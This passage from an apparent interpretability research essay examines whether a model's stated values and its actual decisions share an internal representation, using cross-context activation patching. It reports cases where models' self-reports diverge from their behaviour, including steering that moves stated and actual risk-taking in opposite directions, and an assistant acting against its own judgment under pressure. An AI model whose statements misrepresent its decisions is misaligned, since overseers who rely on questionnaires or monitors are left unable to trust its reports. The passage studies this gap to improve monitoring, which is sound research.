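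The topic alone could produce that 0.40, because activating the concept of honesty may be enough to make a model act more honestly. *Principled Under Pressure* reports a small effect of this kind in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Adding one sentence that named the relevant norm lowered the probability that the model chose the option violating it by 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from reasoning about the stakes.

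The remaining 0.05 may be sampling noise. With 400 matched pairs whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.10. Before accepting a small effect, the researcher should check that the questionnaires differed in stance. If the endorsing runs rated honesty at 5.5 out of 6 and the rejecting runs rated it at 5.2, there was little difference to transfer. The within-context effect of 0.60 also needs an opposite-stance control, since part of it may come from the topic.

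### When the transfer fails

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because value statements and decisions can share a variable that the patch doesn't reach. The recipient's decision may be too firm for the patch to change. Quirke tested the method with a vector already known to represent a task. The vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The test is therefore more informative when the recipient's decision is close.

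The model may also use the variable at different depths in the two tasks. In the inaccurate models that Atkinson and colleagues studied, the most important layer was 38 for reports and 49 for decisions, while in the accurate models it was 38 for both. Copying activations only between matching layers could miss a variable that the model uses early in one task and late in the other. Researchers can try different layers for donor and recipient, but the same direction may not mean the same thing in both layers.

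Even within one layer, the model might store the weight z as (z, 0) in questionnaires and as (0, z) in decisions. Patching the first number would then do nothing to the email. A map that swaps the two numbers would reveal the correspondence, but a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any two mechanisms appear to match. Researchers can guard against this by fitting a linear map between the tasks on other values, such as creativity and security, and testing it only on honesty. If the map succeeded, it would be hard to argue that it had been tailored to the honesty examples. The model would still have two copies of the weight, rather than one variable, unless both come from a common weight in an earlier layer.

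If patching from a value statement to a decision has no effect, that result is more informative when the same procedure works in other cases. The researcher could first test it on a network built to use one variable for both tasks, and then on two different decisions about honesty in the model under study. Suppose a patch from an email task changes how honestly the model fills out a tax return, but a patch from a questionnaire doesn't change how honestly it writes the email. The difference between statements and decisions is then a plausible explanation. If the patch between the two decisions also has no effect, the method may be flawed or the candidate representation may be the wrong one.

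Researchers should also report how large an effect they could have missed. In one of Quirke's tests, none of 32 patched answers followed the donor's operation, so the true rate could still be as high as 10.9%. Averaging over layers can also hide an effect. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), mean recovery between differently worded prompts was 0.10 to 0.30, but for easy tasks the transfer was concentrated at particular layers.

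Transfer may also be partial. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) compares a shared internal state with separate local states, a mixture of states, and several states active at once. All four preserved much of the information needed for later tasks, and the evidence for sharing was that the shared state did so more efficiently. Researchers could similarly test whether one value subspace predicts the effects of patches on new tasks as well as a separate subspace for each task does.

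### Whether the standard is too strict

Developers who only want to monitor or control a model may object that they don't need all this. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on interventions for particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete mechanistic understanding. On the pragmatic view, a probe that reliably predicts dishonest emails is useful even if it detects something other than a value, and a steering vector that makes emails more honest is useful if its side effects are tolerable.

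The objection is sound for these uses, since neither depends on what the model says in a questionnaire. Passing the patching test also wouldn't guarantee a good monitor, because the cost of a refund could still override a shared weight on honesty. Good monitoring doesn't guarantee control either. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe separated hazardous from harmless medical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's own answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards. The mechanistic methods tested there could not correct the model's errors.

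There is more reason for a strict test when a developer uses a model's statements to predict its decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues combined a vector that changed a model's choices with the reverse of one that changed its self-reports. Reported and actual risk-taking then moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A developer relying on a questionnaire would have missed the change in behaviour or even inferred the opposite.

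Steering can artificially separate a model's value statements from its decisions, but ordinary training can also change how they relate. Reblitz-Richardson compared two assistants that Meta and the research institute Ai2 had trained from the same Llama-3.1 base model. Meta's assistant acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Ai2's Tulu 3 showed no detectable gap between judgment and action. A questionnaire that predicts decisions well in one version of a model may therefore mislead in another, and its past accuracy can't show whether a shared mechanism will keep statements and decisions consistent.

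Testing the decisions themselves again after each update often takes less work. Cross-context patching is worth the effort mainly when the decisions that matter are too rare or dangerous to test, and a developer would otherwise have to rely on the model's statements.
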